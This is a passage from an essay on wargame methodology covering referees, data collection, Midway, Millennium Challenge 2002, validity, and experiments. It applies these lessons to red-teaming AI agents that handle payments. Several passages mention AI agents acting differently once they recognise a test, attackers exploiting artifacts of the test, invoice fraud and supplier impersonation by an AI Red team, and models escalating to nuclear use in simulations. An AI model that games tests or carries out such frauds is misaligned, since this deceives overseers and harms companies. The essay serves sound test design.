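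Downes-Martin's conference version of *Adjudication* (2011) describes the power this gives referees. They decide what could happen, which of those things does happen, and what each side learns about it. They often choose the outcome that will lead the players to the problem the sponsor wants to study, so they must also guess what the players will do next. Yet they know no more about the situation than the players do. Downes-Martin asks why any experts who do know more should advise the referees instead of playing.

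He adds evidence from psychology. People are poor at predicting what they would decide with different information, so a player's decision in a game may not show what that person would do in a real crisis. Experienced people also tend to be overconfident about events they can't control. Beliefs, however, change slowly, even when evidence contradicts them. He concludes that analysts should care less about what players decided than about why they decided it, what message they meant to send and how the other side understood it. They should study the referees in the same way.

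Analysts applied part of this proposal in a 2009 nuclear wargame at the Naval War College. They compared the messages each side meant to send with the messages its adversary received, and the response each side wanted with the one it got. They didn't collect the same information from the referees, though Downes-Martin thought this would be easy to add.

The claim about the referees' power is convincing even without the psychology, because anyone who decides both what happened and who finds out can determine much of a game. The claim that referees lack relevant expertise goes too far. Downes-Martin reasons that nobody can be skilled at a novel problem, but a novel problem usually has familiar parts. No one has seen many long campaigns against AI accounts departments, yet a fraud investigator knows how clerks respond to an urgent call, and a bank employee knows how often the bank can recover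 a payment. Referees can use this knowledge if they split a ruling into smaller questions. They could estimate whether the clerk answers, whether the clerk calls back, and whether the bank stops the transfer in time, rather than estimating in one step whether Red gets the money.

Experienced wargamers limit expert judgement in this way. Turnitsa concludes that some games will still need human referees, who should have better tools. Mouat would ask experts about technical matters, such as whether a particular hack is possible, as long as they explain their reasons. For conflicts between people, he cites research by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong in which role-playing predicted decisions better than expert opinion. If that holds for fraud, testers would learn more about the clerk by having someone play the role than by asking a panel of experts.

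The proposal to keep players' reasons is difficult to carry out because players may not know them. Downes-Martin quotes research that people "are not aware of the reasons that move them", which casts doubt on the reasons they give as well as on their predictions. In his diagram of the argument, he acknowledges that what people say about their beliefs is unreliable. Analysts would have to infer beliefs by comparing a player's statements with what the player did and expected. He also hypothesises that beliefs in a game predict beliefs in real life, but does not test this.

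At the 2022 meeting, Pete Pellegrino told wargamers that if they focused on the referees' outcomes instead of the players' decisions, "you've got your eye on the wrong ball". He and Downes-Martin agree that those outcomes aren't the main product of a game, but Pellegrino puts decisions first.

For a test that mixes people and AI agents, each of them is partly right. A human supervisor in a game stands in for many supervisors on many ordinary days, so the supervisor's reasoning may be more useful than the single decision. An AI agent in a test can be the same software the company will use, with the same tools and instructions. Its decisions are then direct samples of its behaviour, unless it acts differently because it has recognised the test. Its explanations need the same caution as the reasons an AI Red writes on a move sheet. Testers should record both decisions and reasoning, but give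 more weight to the agents' decisions and the humans' reasoning.

Downes-Martin's comparison of messages sent and received suits multi-agent systems particularly well. One agent might write that an invoice "looks approved", and the next might treat this as permission to pay. Each agent's log would look reasonable by itself, so an analyst would find the fault only by comparing the two.

### The data plan and the observers

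Burns and colleagues describe how their department began planning the analysis before the game, after staff recognised that it couldn't wait until play was over. The sponsor first agrees on a problem, a purpose and a short list of objectives. The lead analyst turns these into research questions and writes a data collection and analysis plan, which specifies what the team will record, how, and what it will do with the records. If an activity doesn't help answer any of the questions, the analyst may ask the designer to remove it. The team then tries the plan on made-up data during a full test of the game.

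Preparing and analysing a wargame takes much longer than playing it. The draft schedule for a 2013 game about fighting with degraded communications began in early November 2012 and included a test of the design and two rehearsals. The players would spend five days on the game, from 29 April to 3 May, and the sponsor would receive the report two months later.

A plan fixed in advance stops testers from choosing a flattering measure once they know the results. Without one, a company that set out to measure money lost could report the number of attacks blocked instead, if that looked better. The plan also reveals missing data while there is still time to collect it. If the question is how long supervisors take to become suspicious, someone must record when they become suspicious, because the system's logs will record only when they acted.

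In the Naval War College's games, data collectors sit with the players and write down the main points of the discussion and why they matter. Each cell often has two collectors so that the analysts can compare their accounts. The team also surveys the players' expertise. The lead analyst meets the collectors at the end of the day and may ask for changes to the game if important data are missing. Testers should log such changes along with control's other interventions.

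The observers are still needed when a computer logs the game. OpAnalytics warns that a replay is rarely enough for analysis, because it leaves out the players' reasoning and the diagnostic records that analysts need to trace an odd result to its source. In an agent test, those records would include exactly what each agent could read when it acted, which version of the model was running, and every ruling with the estimates behind it. Without them, an analyst may be unable to tell a successful attack from a fault in the test.

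Surveys after each turn can capture what the players meant. Burns, Berbrick and colleagues report that other cells sometimes misread or missed signals that one cell thought were obvious. They add that survey questions can influence the players by suggesting options. For example, "What are you working on, and why?" gives a supervisor much less of a hint than "Do you suspect the invoice agent?"

### Debrief, review and report

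Players forget quickly, and they reinterpret their decisions once they learn what was really happening. The debrief should therefore start as soon as play ends, and each cell should give its account before it hears the other's. In the port game, Blue would first explain why it closed the southern channel, and Red would then reveal that the channel had no mines. For the accounts department, the debrief would show what the supervisors believed during the attack, which inspecting the software later could not reveal.

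Burns and colleagues nearly always end a game with a plenary session, in which players from every cell answer questions the analyst has prepared. The players type their own answers into a shared program, while data collectors take notes on the discussion. Written answers give quieter or junior players a chance to disagree with a confident superior.

The after-action review goes further, because the participants reconstruct the game together, with all the facts. In the usual military format, they ask what they intended to happen, what happened, why the two differed and what to change. In an agent test, Red could show when it first gained access, and Blue could show what it saw at that moment. They could then look for the earliest point when someone had enough information to stop the attack. That point may come well before the step that finally failed, and an attack success rate can't show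 it.

The first written account of a game should be cautious. OpAnalytics warns that analysts may commit themselves to a result in the excitement of finishing and later find that the records don't support it. It recommends a "quick look report" that paraphrases what participants said, so they can correct it, and states where they still disagree. A fuller report follows with the methods, participants and scenarios.

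At the Naval War College, this fuller report takes up to two months. Analysts read all the material and label passages by topic, using some labels chosen before the game and others they develop as they read. They may start with dozens of labels and usually reduce them to between four and seven categories, then use these to draw out themes relevant to the research questions. The handbook tells them to make the report relevant and useful to the sponsor. This is reasonable, but it could encourage a company testing its own product to leave out unwelcome findings.

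A report on an agent test should separate what the testers observed, what the referees decided and what the analysts inferred. "The agent sent £9,000 to Red's account at 10.42" is an observation. "The bank failed to recover the money" may be a ruling based on estimates and a roll of the dice, in which case it isn't evidence about banks. "Supervisors need a way to suspend a single supplier" is an inference that another analyst might dispute.

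Readers can easily miss these differences. Reid Pauly, a political scientist at Brown University, used the records of Cold War games to study when American officials would use nuclear weapons, and found them very reluctant. In one of the few exceptions he described at the 2022 meeting, the team playing the Soviet Union had submitted an order for a pre-emptive strike as a contingency, but never had the chance to carry it out. One participant in the meeting suggested that control should have asked the players whether they really wanted to strike, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it.

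## What past wargames and their critics show about validity

Supporters of wargaming often cite the US Naval War College, whose students gamed a war with Japan for two decades before it began. Critics often cite the Japanese navy's games before the Battle of Midway and an American exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002, because the organisers of both overruled a result that went against their own side.

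### The Newport games before 1941

William McCarty Little, who joined the Naval War College's faculty in 1887, developed two-sided wargames there, according to *Trends in Modern War Gaming*. Between the world wars, the college's student officers often played against Japan. They moved model ships across a marked floor while referees calculated damage from tables. In longer games, they tried to bring a fleet across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines.

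Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had studied at Newport and commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, later said that people there had played out the conflict in so many ways that only the kamikaze attacks near the end came as a surprise. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023) notes that the Defense Department still credits wargames with key contributions to its planning for the Pacific.

Nimitz knew both the games and the war, but he was speaking years later in praise of his old college. His remark can't be literally true, since the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the fleet. It is also weaker evidence than it seems, because if enough officers play a war in every way they can think of, some of the games will resemble whatever happens. Playing so many versions may have prepared the officers well, but it couldn't have told them which one to expect.

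The evidence is better for one finding. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, writes that the games repeatedly showed how much the fleet would need the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana islands as supply bases on the way to the Philippines. American forces did advance through the Marshalls and Marianas in 1944 before they returned to the Philippines. Rubel chaired the college's wargaming department, so he had an interest in its reputation, but he takes this from a historian's study of the navy's war plans. Despite the games' findings, officers who wanted to sail straight from Hawaii prevailed until the mid-1930s. The case suggests that a game can find something true and have little effect for years. It doesn't show that the navy needed games to find it, because anyone measuring distances and fuel might have reached the same conclusion.

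### The Japanese games before Midway

In the spring of 1942, the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet wargamed their plan to capture Midway, an American-held atoll. During the game, American bombers from the atoll sank a Japanese carrier, and the umpires returned it to play. Historians have often treated that ruling as a sign of overconfidence after a run of victories.

Rubel defends the umpires. The carrier sank because of a lucky dice roll for bombers in level flight, which had proved poor at hitting ships. He compares it to a classroom game in which a small Red force hammered a larger Blue fleet by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times in a row. The chance of that is about 3 in 10,000. Most wargames are played only once, so a freak result early on can distort everything after it.

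The umpires were probably right about the bombers, since aircraft from the atoll hit none of the Japanese carriers in the actual battle. But umpires who correct only the unlikely results that hurt their own side will bias a game even if each correction is sensible, so any rule about unlikely results has to apply to both sides.

More importantly, someone asked during the same game what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carrier force while it was attacking Midway. The plan depended on surprise, and the planners didn't change it, even to send more search aircraft to the north-east. In June, American carriers were waiting there, and Japan lost all four carriers it had sent against the atoll.

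The source for this story is weak. Rubel relies on a book by Mitsuo Fuchida, the airman who led the attack on Pearl Harbor, which appeared in English in 1955. Fuchida wrote it while people were still assigning blame for the defeat. Later historians, including Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, have rejected another of his claims, that the Japanese carriers were minutes from launching a decisive strike when American bombs hit them. His account of the game may still be accurate, but it isn't strong evidence for details such as who changed which ruling and why.

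### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge is much better documented, because both sides argued their case publicly within weeks. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the American services to fight together, ran it in July and August 2002 with over 13,500 personnel. The exercise combined real troops, ships and aircraft at training sites with simulated forces. The scenario, set in 2007, pitted Blue against a rogue commander in the Gulf. Joint Forces Command wanted to assess a concept called rapid decisive operations and supporting ideas such as effects-based operations, which combine military force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure.

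Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led Red. A year earlier, he had complained when the command told Congress that a previous exercise had corroborated its ideas. According to War on the Rocks, the command promised him that the next exercise would be honest and allow free play, and its head, General Kernan, announced beforehand that Red could win.

In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) writes that Red struck first because Blue had moved a fleet into the Gulf and issued eight demands with a deadline. Red rehearsed its attack with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft, and Blue didn't react. The attack itself defeated the simulated battle group in ten minutes, according to the National Security Archive (2024). An experienced naval officer judged that Blue's losses included major warships and amphibious ships, but control ruled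 that only four ships had sunk, none of them major warships or amphibious ships. Van Riper writes that control chose the number so that Blue would have enough ships left to continue.

From 29 July, the exercise director sent instructions directly to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Red's air defences had to switch on their radars so that Blue could find and bomb them, and control planned to turn off any survivors if the bombing failed. For part of the exercise, Red's ground forces could not start a fight at night, although Blue's could. Control also refused Red's requests to use chemical weapons. When Blue lacked the strength to capture four islands, control had Red surrender two of them. When Blue couldn't find Red's commander, control scripted his location each day until Blue killed him, as scheduled.

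Kernan answered these complaints at a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise, and hadn't known all the practical limits. The transport aircraft for the landings were available for only 36 hours. In a real war, Blue would have waited for chemicals to disperse or landed elsewhere, but in the experiment it had neither the time nor another training area. He denied that the command had decided the outcome in advance.

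He also gave reasons to doubt the sinking of the fleet. Ships in the live landings had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions, so the simulated fleet sat within sight of Red's shore instead of beyond the horizon. The staff had also switched off the software for the ships' defences because it had been firing at civilian traffic. Van Riper answers part of this objection. After the organisers found that Blue's ships could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, the naval officer removed every hit by such missiles and concluded that this would have saved only one cruiser, but he did not correct for the ships' positions.

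Both men have a good case because they object to different conclusions. The sinking doesn't show that a real fleet would have lost in ten minutes, and Blue's later success doesn't show that its methods would beat an enemy who could fight back. Restoring the ships was reasonable when thousands of people were waiting to train, but from then on the exercise could test only things that didn't depend on a free opponent, such as how fast the headquarters made plans. Kernan acknowledged that he had forced one raid because he cared more about how the commander planned it than about whether it succeeded. He also said that effects-based operations weren't ready, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the command simply announced success.

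Neither man was impartial. Van Riper finished his report three days before the exercise officially ended, and Kernan spoke while a team of about 200 was still analysing the data. The Pentagon released only part of Van Riper's report, eleven years after the National Security Archive asked for it. But the two men agree that Red sank the fleet and that control did not allow the chemical weapons, so those facts are fairly reliable.

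Later events did not settle the dispute. Nate Jones, who requested the report, believes it foreshadowed the difficulties American forces faced in Iraq from 2003. But Iraq had no comparable force at sea. Baghdad also fell in about three weeks, which a believer in rapid decisive operations could cite in reply to a critic who pointed to the long insurgency that followed.

Testers of AI agents will also want to restore a system that fails on the first morning, because they have paid for the rest of the week. They should report the failure as one result and everything after the repair as another. They could also copy the format of Van Riper's report, which lists each restriction on Red and rates how much it limits the conclusions. For example, he considered the biased simulated news broadcasts a minor problem but the scripted battles a very significant one.

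### Why famous games can't provide an accuracy rate

Famous cases can't show how often wargames turn out to be right, because people remember the games that resembled a later war or embarrassed senior officers and forget the rest. Suppose a navy plays 200 games about a possible war and each produces ten notable findings. If one finding in a hundred matches later events by luck, historians will have 20 impressive successes to write about. They would need the other 1,980 findings to see that chance could explain the matches. Many wargame records are secret, and GAO found that even people inside the Defense Department faced barriers to getting wargame data.

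Each war also happens only once. If a game suggests that Blue has a 70% chance of winning and Blue loses, the estimate may still have been sound. A good warning can even look wrong because people acted on it. If the Japanese had searched north-east of Midway, found the American carriers and driven them off, the question about an ambush might now seem needless.

AI testers can do much better than wargamers here, because they can run the same attack 200 times from the same saved state, keep every result and measure how often it works in the test. Comparing that rate with the success rate of real attacks is still difficult, because companies don't detect every attack and usually repair whatever the test exposed. Selective memory could also become a bigger problem, since a company that can run a thousand tests has more flattering results to choose from. It could guard against this by registering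 each test before it starts and publishing the full list.

### What validity means

Validity is the degree to which a game or test supports the conclusion drawn from it, so one game can be valid for some conclusions and not others. During Millennium Challenge, a commander aboard a transport aircraft stayed in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders, except for about 15 minutes. The equipment and the flight were real, so Kernan could reasonably cite this as evidence about the communications equipment, but it was not evidence about whether Blue would win.

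Social scientists distinguish several kinds of validity, each of which can fail separately. Suppose a company adds a filter to its AI accounts department and Red steals less money in the next game. If control also told Red to be gentler, the test lacks internal validity, because the filter may not have caused the drop in theft. If Red copied the customer list instead and nobody counted that, the test lacks construct validity, because the amount stolen was a poor measure of security. If the filter worked only because the simulated clerks were much more alert than real ones, the result lacks external validity, because it won't hold outside the test.

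A game has face validity if it looks realistic to people who know the subject. Face validity helps keep players interested, but it is the weakest reason to believe a result. Rubel warns that games can produce "valid-looking garbage" and that sponsors may call a large game a success while its players and analysts criticise it in private.

*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) uses a definition from Perla's earlier work, in which a game is valid to the extent that its process and results represent real problems rather than problems the game created. Testers of AI agents can apply this standard by asking, whenever an attack succeeds or fails, whether the same thing would have happened without some feature that exists only in the test.

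### Prediction and discovery

Rubel thinks it is too simple to say, as wargamers commonly do, that games produce insights rather than predictions. To help people decide, knowledge has to be predictive to some extent about what their choices will lead to. But war involves so many accidents that even the right decision can fail, and a game can't forecast how a decision will turn out. He calls the knowledge from games "indicative", meaning that it can point to possibilities and to likely links between causes and effects, which people must then judge for themselves.

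This position could become an excuse. If organisers present every finding as an insight, no later event can prove them wrong, and they can't learn from their mistakes. But people can often check a discovery by other means. Rubel describes a game in which a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive, which it could confirm by looking up the rule. Another game showed that none of the services had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault, which they could check against their budgets. Becca Wasser, who ran wargames at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the journalist Chris Gordon that the Defense Department should always pair game results with other research.

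The objection matters much less when testers are looking for weaknesses in software. If Red gets an agent to pay a false invoice, the developers can replay the attack, change the system and see whether the attack still works. They can know that the weakness existed without predicting anything, but estimating how much money the company will lose next year requires a prediction, and the objection applies fully to that estimate.

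Repetition helps with only some kinds of uncertainty. Rubel uses a scale devised by Hanley, which runs from problems with known odds, through problems that depend on an opponent's choices, to problems that people understand too poorly to define. Much of war involves this last condition, which Hanley calls structural indeterminacy. In an agent test, testers can measure the model's random variation by running it many times, and they can explore an attacker's choices by using several different Reds. But more runs won't reveal an attack through a tool that the company hasn't bought yet.

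Rubel makes an exception to his rule that games aren't experiments. In some games, players sit in separate cells and send one another orders over a network. Their communication is real even though the battle is simulated, so analysts can treat what they learn about the communication as experimental data, preferably from repeated runs. The same reasoning applies to what a company's own AI agents do in a test, though not to what an invented bank or customer does. Researchers have since run repeated games as experiments, with people and with language models as players.

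### Faults inside the game

Weuve and colleagues define a pathology as anything that stops a game from meeting its objectives. They divide a game into ten elements, including its scenario, data, models, rules, participants and analysis, and list how each can fail. They drew on their own experience of failed games and on Perla's account of game design, after a search for theory that they call somewhat futile. Their list is therefore useful as warnings, but it can't show how common each fault is.

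Some faults lie in hidden assumptions. In one large college game, Blue players kept complaining about the results of their air attacks. The staff investigated and found that the computer model gave Blue's aircraft only 25% of their normal effectiveness at night. The rule dated from before night-vision equipment came into use and had remained through later updates. Weuve and colleagues warn that such errors persist because programmers reuse code.

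This problem gets worse when testers automate everything. Repetition reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct a wrong assumption. If a program mistakes payments to genuine suppliers for fraud, running it 10,000 times produces a precise but wrong answer, and there may be no human player, like the air commander, to object. Testers should have someone who knows the business read a sample of individual runs, especially those with results that seem odd.

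Players can also exploit the game instead of the situation it represents. One naval officer, playing a computerised training game, kept his ships' radars off until the computer switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns. He knew the switch meant that missiles were on the way, so he turned on the radars and shot the missiles down. An automated attacker that can try thousands of approaches is even more likely to find such a shortcut. An AI agent on the defending side might also notice that test emails all arrive at the same second. Testers can look for these cues by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as arrival times, and checking whether the results change.

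Rubel describes a subtler distortion in the Naval War College's Global game of 2000. Blue's commanders had to act very quickly to avoid catastrophic losses at the start of a war. A few experts in the control cell played the national government, and the game's directors pressed them for fast decisions. Blue struck first and won easily, and the official verdict was that computer networks had given its commanders a valuable advantage in speed. Rubel, who watched the game, thinks it could not support that conclusion because the simulated government had behaved so unrealistically. A company would make the same mistake if it simulated a manager who approves every security request within a minute and then praised its agents for responding quickly.

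Human players also take more risks than they would in war, partly because nobody dies and partly because they face no consequences after the last turn. In Cold War games, Blue players often lost amphibious ships they had left in exposed positions. Red players may stop trying if control restricts them too heavily. An AI Red won't give up in frustration, but it can't be imprisoned, so it may attempt frauds that a real criminal would consider too dangerous. Testers can partly correct for this by ending the AI's game when Blue identifies it and by not telling it how many turns the game will last.

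Analysts can also go wrong after play by counting how often something happens across different games. Rubel asks readers to imagine two games in which several ships of a new type sink. In one, the referees carefully assessed the ships' defences. In the other, they sank the ships on purpose to see how headquarters would handle the reports. Adding the losses together would be meaningless. He would instead combine what each game shows about a different part of the problem. AI testers should be equally careful about averaging attack success rates across benchmarks, though they can run the same agent again under one set of rules, which wargamers usually cannot do.

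### Sponsors and unwelcome results

Rubel calls results "whispers" when they are easy to ignore because they are subtle or threatening. His main example is the question about an ambush at Midway. He doesn't trust an organisation with a doctrine, a budget or a deadline to protect to hear the whispers in its own games. Contractors are only a partial solution, since they generally hope for more work from the same sponsor. Military colleges can be more independent, but only if nobody can punish their staff for an uncomfortable result.

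Weuve and colleagues list several ways in which sponsors spoil a game. Sponsors may design it so that only one outcome is possible, reject conclusions they dislike, or read the first quick summary without waiting for the analysis. Some hold a discussion, call it a wargame and report that it "demonstrated" something. Weuve and colleagues also warn against claiming that a game has validated a concept, because a game can only raise issues about one. CNAS's *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022) goes further and says that many wargames lead to reports based on bad data and influenced by institutional and personal bias. The article was arguing for a new organisation to fix this, and its charge is broader than any evidence in the historical cases.

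Sponsors can fairly reply that persuading people, or getting them to work together, can be a legitimate purpose for a game, and Rubel notes that many organisations use games in this way. Weuve and colleagues also accept such purposes, provided that the organisers state them as objectives and the analysis reflects them. But their definition of a healthy game has a gap, because a game designed to win support for a bad idea counts as healthy if it wins that support. They admit that a healthy game can have harmful side effects.

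Sponsor pressure is probably worse in tests of AI agents, because the same company may build the agent, design the test, choose the attackers, judge the results and sell the product. When a launch date is close, the company also faces the Japanese planners' problem, because a serious finding may come too late to redesign anything. But outsiders could check such a test far more easily than a wargame. If the company gives an independent team the same version of the agent, the saved starting state and the complete logs, that team can rerun the test and try attacks the company left out.

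Rubel's main remedies were an independent team and a rule that results go straight to the head of the sponsoring organisation, before staff can soften them. Weuve and colleagues include a proposal for an inspector general to observe and criticise major wargames. Both proposals would suit AI companies, although an inspector whom the company pays and can dismiss would have the same difficulty as Rubel's contractors.

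Professional standards are another possible remedy, and in 2006 Rubel called for a guild to set them. When GAO reviewed the Defense Department's analytic wargames from 2017 to 2021, it found that no central office was in charge of them and that the department had not assessed the risks of relying on outside providers. GAO also identified 13 quality principles common to the frameworks in use. Officials defended the variety of methods, saying a single approach would be too limiting for such different problems. That is reasonable, but an organisation can use different methods and still keep complete records and train its referees.

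GAO has since closed three of its ten recommendations, after the Navy, Air Force and Space Force set standards for their wargaming staff. The Navy now has qualifications for game directors, developers and analysts, and its War College created a two-week introductory course in 2026. The recommendations on sharing data and assessing outside providers remain open. GAO did not try to measure whether the games had led to better decisions, so its review doesn't resolve one practitioner's complaint in War on the Rocks that "we still don't know if the department's wargames are working".

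## Experiments with human players and with language models as players

Most organisers run a wargame once, with one group of players, so they can't tell whether the result came from the situation, the players or luck. Researchers can turn a game into an experiment by having many groups play it, changing one feature for some groups chosen at random, and comparing the outcomes. With enough groups, random assignment spreads cautious and reckless players about evenly between the versions, so a large difference in outcomes probably comes from the changed feature.

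A company could use this method to test whether its AI accounts department needs a rule that clerks call suppliers back before paying a new account. It might run 60 games, 30 with the rule and 30 without, and compare how much money Red steals. The sample size is the number of games. Five supervisors who argue and then make one decision count as one observation, because they have influenced one another.

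### Cyber attacks in a nuclear crisis

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports one of the first large series of this kind. The series tested whether cyber attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons would make nuclear war more likely. Over two years, 580 people in 115 teams played the game at universities, military colleges and laboratories in several countries, and online.

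Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an invented state. A neighbour of equal strength had stirred up a revolt in a disputed region and claimed the territory. Teams were randomly assigned to four groups. The first had a cyber exploit that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, the second learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them, the third had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a control group had neither. The teams chose from sixteen actions and explained their plan in writing. They then did the same for a second scenario, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike. The two scenarios took about three hours.

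In the first scenario, no team launched a nuclear attack, though a third of the teams put their nuclear forces on alert. In the second, only teams with an exploit attacked. Many scholars had expected vulnerable states to strike first, for fear of losing the ability to strike.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
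| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

These percentages represent few teams. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21% is roughly six teams and 11% roughly three, so the gap between those two groups could easily be luck. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is more convincing. If having an exploit made no difference, the chance that all nine teams that attacked would have one is about 1 in 500.

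Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. The handouts described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical, hedged language, yet players tended to trust their own exploit and play down their own vulnerability. But the organisers also told teams in the handout that the exploit had a high probability of success, so teams that relied on it were partly trusting the organisers. The plans of teams that had no exploit are better evidence of overconfidence, because in the second scenario a little over 30% of those teams included one anyway.

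Some vulnerable teams also gave lower-ranking commanders authority to launch, or planned to automate the decision, so that a cyber attack on the leadership couldn't prevent retaliation. A count of nuclear strikes wouldn't have shown these responses, which protect the deterrent but make an accidental launch more likely.

Schneider and colleagues left out the opponent and the adjudicator to make the teams comparable. Every team got the same second scenario, whatever it had done in the first, and the neighbour never reacted. The results show what people plan to do in a crisis, but not how an enemy would respond or how the exchange would end.

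### One question, asked in a game and in a survey

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, kept human opponents but replaced the referee with software. In their online game, SIGNAL, three players compete on a map of hexagons for five rounds. They score points by building towns and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. Two of the players' countries have nuclear weapons. In each round, the players put down tokens and face-down cards to hint at what they may do, or to bluff about it. Then, in a random order, they decide which cards to play, and fixed rules determine the results.

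Reddie and Goldblum tested whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. In 209 games, the two nuclear powers had only large weapons, which each destroy six hexagons. In another 216 games, they also had a precise weapon that destroys one hexagon and a weapon that disables the infrastructure on one hexagon.

Using logistic regression, Reddie and Goldblum estimated that 73% of games with only large weapons involved nuclear use, or about 2.67 games with nuclear use for every game without (log-odds 0.981). Adding smaller weapons raised the estimated odds by only 2% (0.021 in log-odds, standard error 0.218). This estimate is imprecise, and the data fit anything from odds a third lower to odds more than half higher.

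They also tested this with a survey that asked 208 people to advise a leader about a rival's new military base, a cyber attack and a nuclear threat. The coefficients in the results table imply that the smaller weapons raised the share of people who recommended nuclear use from about 33% to 64%. (The text of the article gives a slightly smaller coefficient, which would make the second figure 60%.) The difference between the game and survey results is too large to be easily explained by chance.

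One likely reason is that survey respondents could recommend as many options as they liked without giving anything up, whereas in SIGNAL preparing a nuclear card uses up a token and the victim may retaliate. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each respondent's top choice, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Nobody knows which method comes closer to what a government would do. But since the two methods gave different results, an AI agent's answer to a single prompt about how it would handle a suspicious invoice may not match what it would do after forty turns of work.

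Human players used nuclear weapons in 73% of SIGNAL games, while only 9% of teams did so in the more dangerous of Schneider and colleagues' scenarios. SIGNAL's players sat alone at a computer, collecting points on a map of imaginary countries. The teams had to imagine themselves as a cabinet, and their members had to persuade one another. One team member who pushed for a nuclear strike reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive". The two games differ in too many ways to tell which feature mattered most, but players' willingness to use nuclear weapons clearly depends a great deal on which game they are playing.

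### Control and creativity

In *Wargaming for International Relations research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue for using games in research because nuclear crises are rare and governments keep their deliberations secret, which leaves scholars little else to study. Rachel Tecott of the US Naval War College describes in *Article Review 157* (Tecott, 2022) the advantages they think games have over surveys. Researchers can recruit players who resemble real decision-makers, and the players become more involved in the situation and have to deal with one another and with the results of their own choices.

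Neither of the large experiments had all of these advantages. The teams in the cyber game never faced the results of their plans, and some of SIGNAL's players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for money. Tecott notes that making a game more absorbing often makes it harder to isolate the effect of one feature. She also doubts that it is enough for a game to be more realistic than a survey, since nobody in a game is responsible for millions of deaths. This doubt is less serious for games about fraud, because approving a false invoice in a game feels much more like approving one at work.

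Wargamers instead object that control removes the creativity that games are meant to reveal. If every team must choose from sixteen actions, no team can propose an action the designers did not anticipate. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, nonetheless wants governments and funders to invest in experimental wargames as a source of evidence about how people behave.

Control limited what players in these experiments could do, but they still surprised the researchers. Schneider and colleagues let teams write freely as well as choose from the list, which is how they discovered the imaginary exploits and some of the plans to automate retaliation. SIGNAL's players negotiated promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and made and broke alliances. Chess also shows that players can be creative within strict rules, but it is a weaker comparison because a chess player can't bribe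 the arbiter, and an attacker on a company's payments might do something much like that.

Still, an experiment is a slow way to look for surprises, because the researchers have to keep the design fixed while the games run. Testers of AI agents could start with a few free games to find methods of attack. If Red discovers that it can impersonate a supplier by telephoning on the last day of the month, the testers could then run a controlled series to measure how often the trick works and whether a callback rule stops it.

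### Experts and non-experts

Experts are expensive and hard to recruit in large numbers, so experimenters often use whoever is available. In Schneider and colleagues' games, about 15% of players had cyber expertise and 16% had nuclear expertise. Both experts and students used the cyber exploit, but Schneider and colleagues left a detailed comparison of the two groups for later research.

Reddie and Goldblum compared players by education, work in national security and self-reported knowledge of nuclear issues. They found only negligible differences in whether a game included nuclear use, and they cite a 2022 study by Joshua Kertzer that found little evidence of gaps between elites and the public. But their tables also show that each additional player with a background in national security raised the odds that someone would use a large nuclear weapon by about 40%, a statistically significant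 effect. There was weaker evidence that players who said they knew about nuclear issues were somewhat less likely to use nuclear weapons first. With so many comparisons, one or two of the results could be due to chance.

Some Red roles still need experts. These studies test whether experts have different attitudes to force, and everyone in SIGNAL gets the same cards, so experts have little chance to use their professional knowledge. A fraud investigator in the Red cell knows, for example, how criminals find out who approves payments. Students might be nearly as good as experts at showing how a tired supervisor weighs a warning against a deadline, but they would probably be much worse at inventing the fraud.

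### Language models take the players' seats

Computers have played in wargames for decades, but programmers used to have to write each player's reasoning as rules. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a 1980s automated wargame whose builders expected to spend most of 1984 turning prose descriptions into fewer than half a dozen models of how a country might escalate. The paper introduces Snow Globe, software that lets a user give the prose description directly to a language model. The model can then respond to actions that nobody listed in advance.

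Two studies from 2024 raised early concerns about how language models behave as players. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run countries in a simulated conflict without human oversight and scored how far their actions escalated it. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reports that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts, working in teams, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate such teams. According to Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the people and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents, which is a serious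 weakness for an adversary cell because its job is to play one particular opponent.

Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, then ran a more elaborate tournament between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

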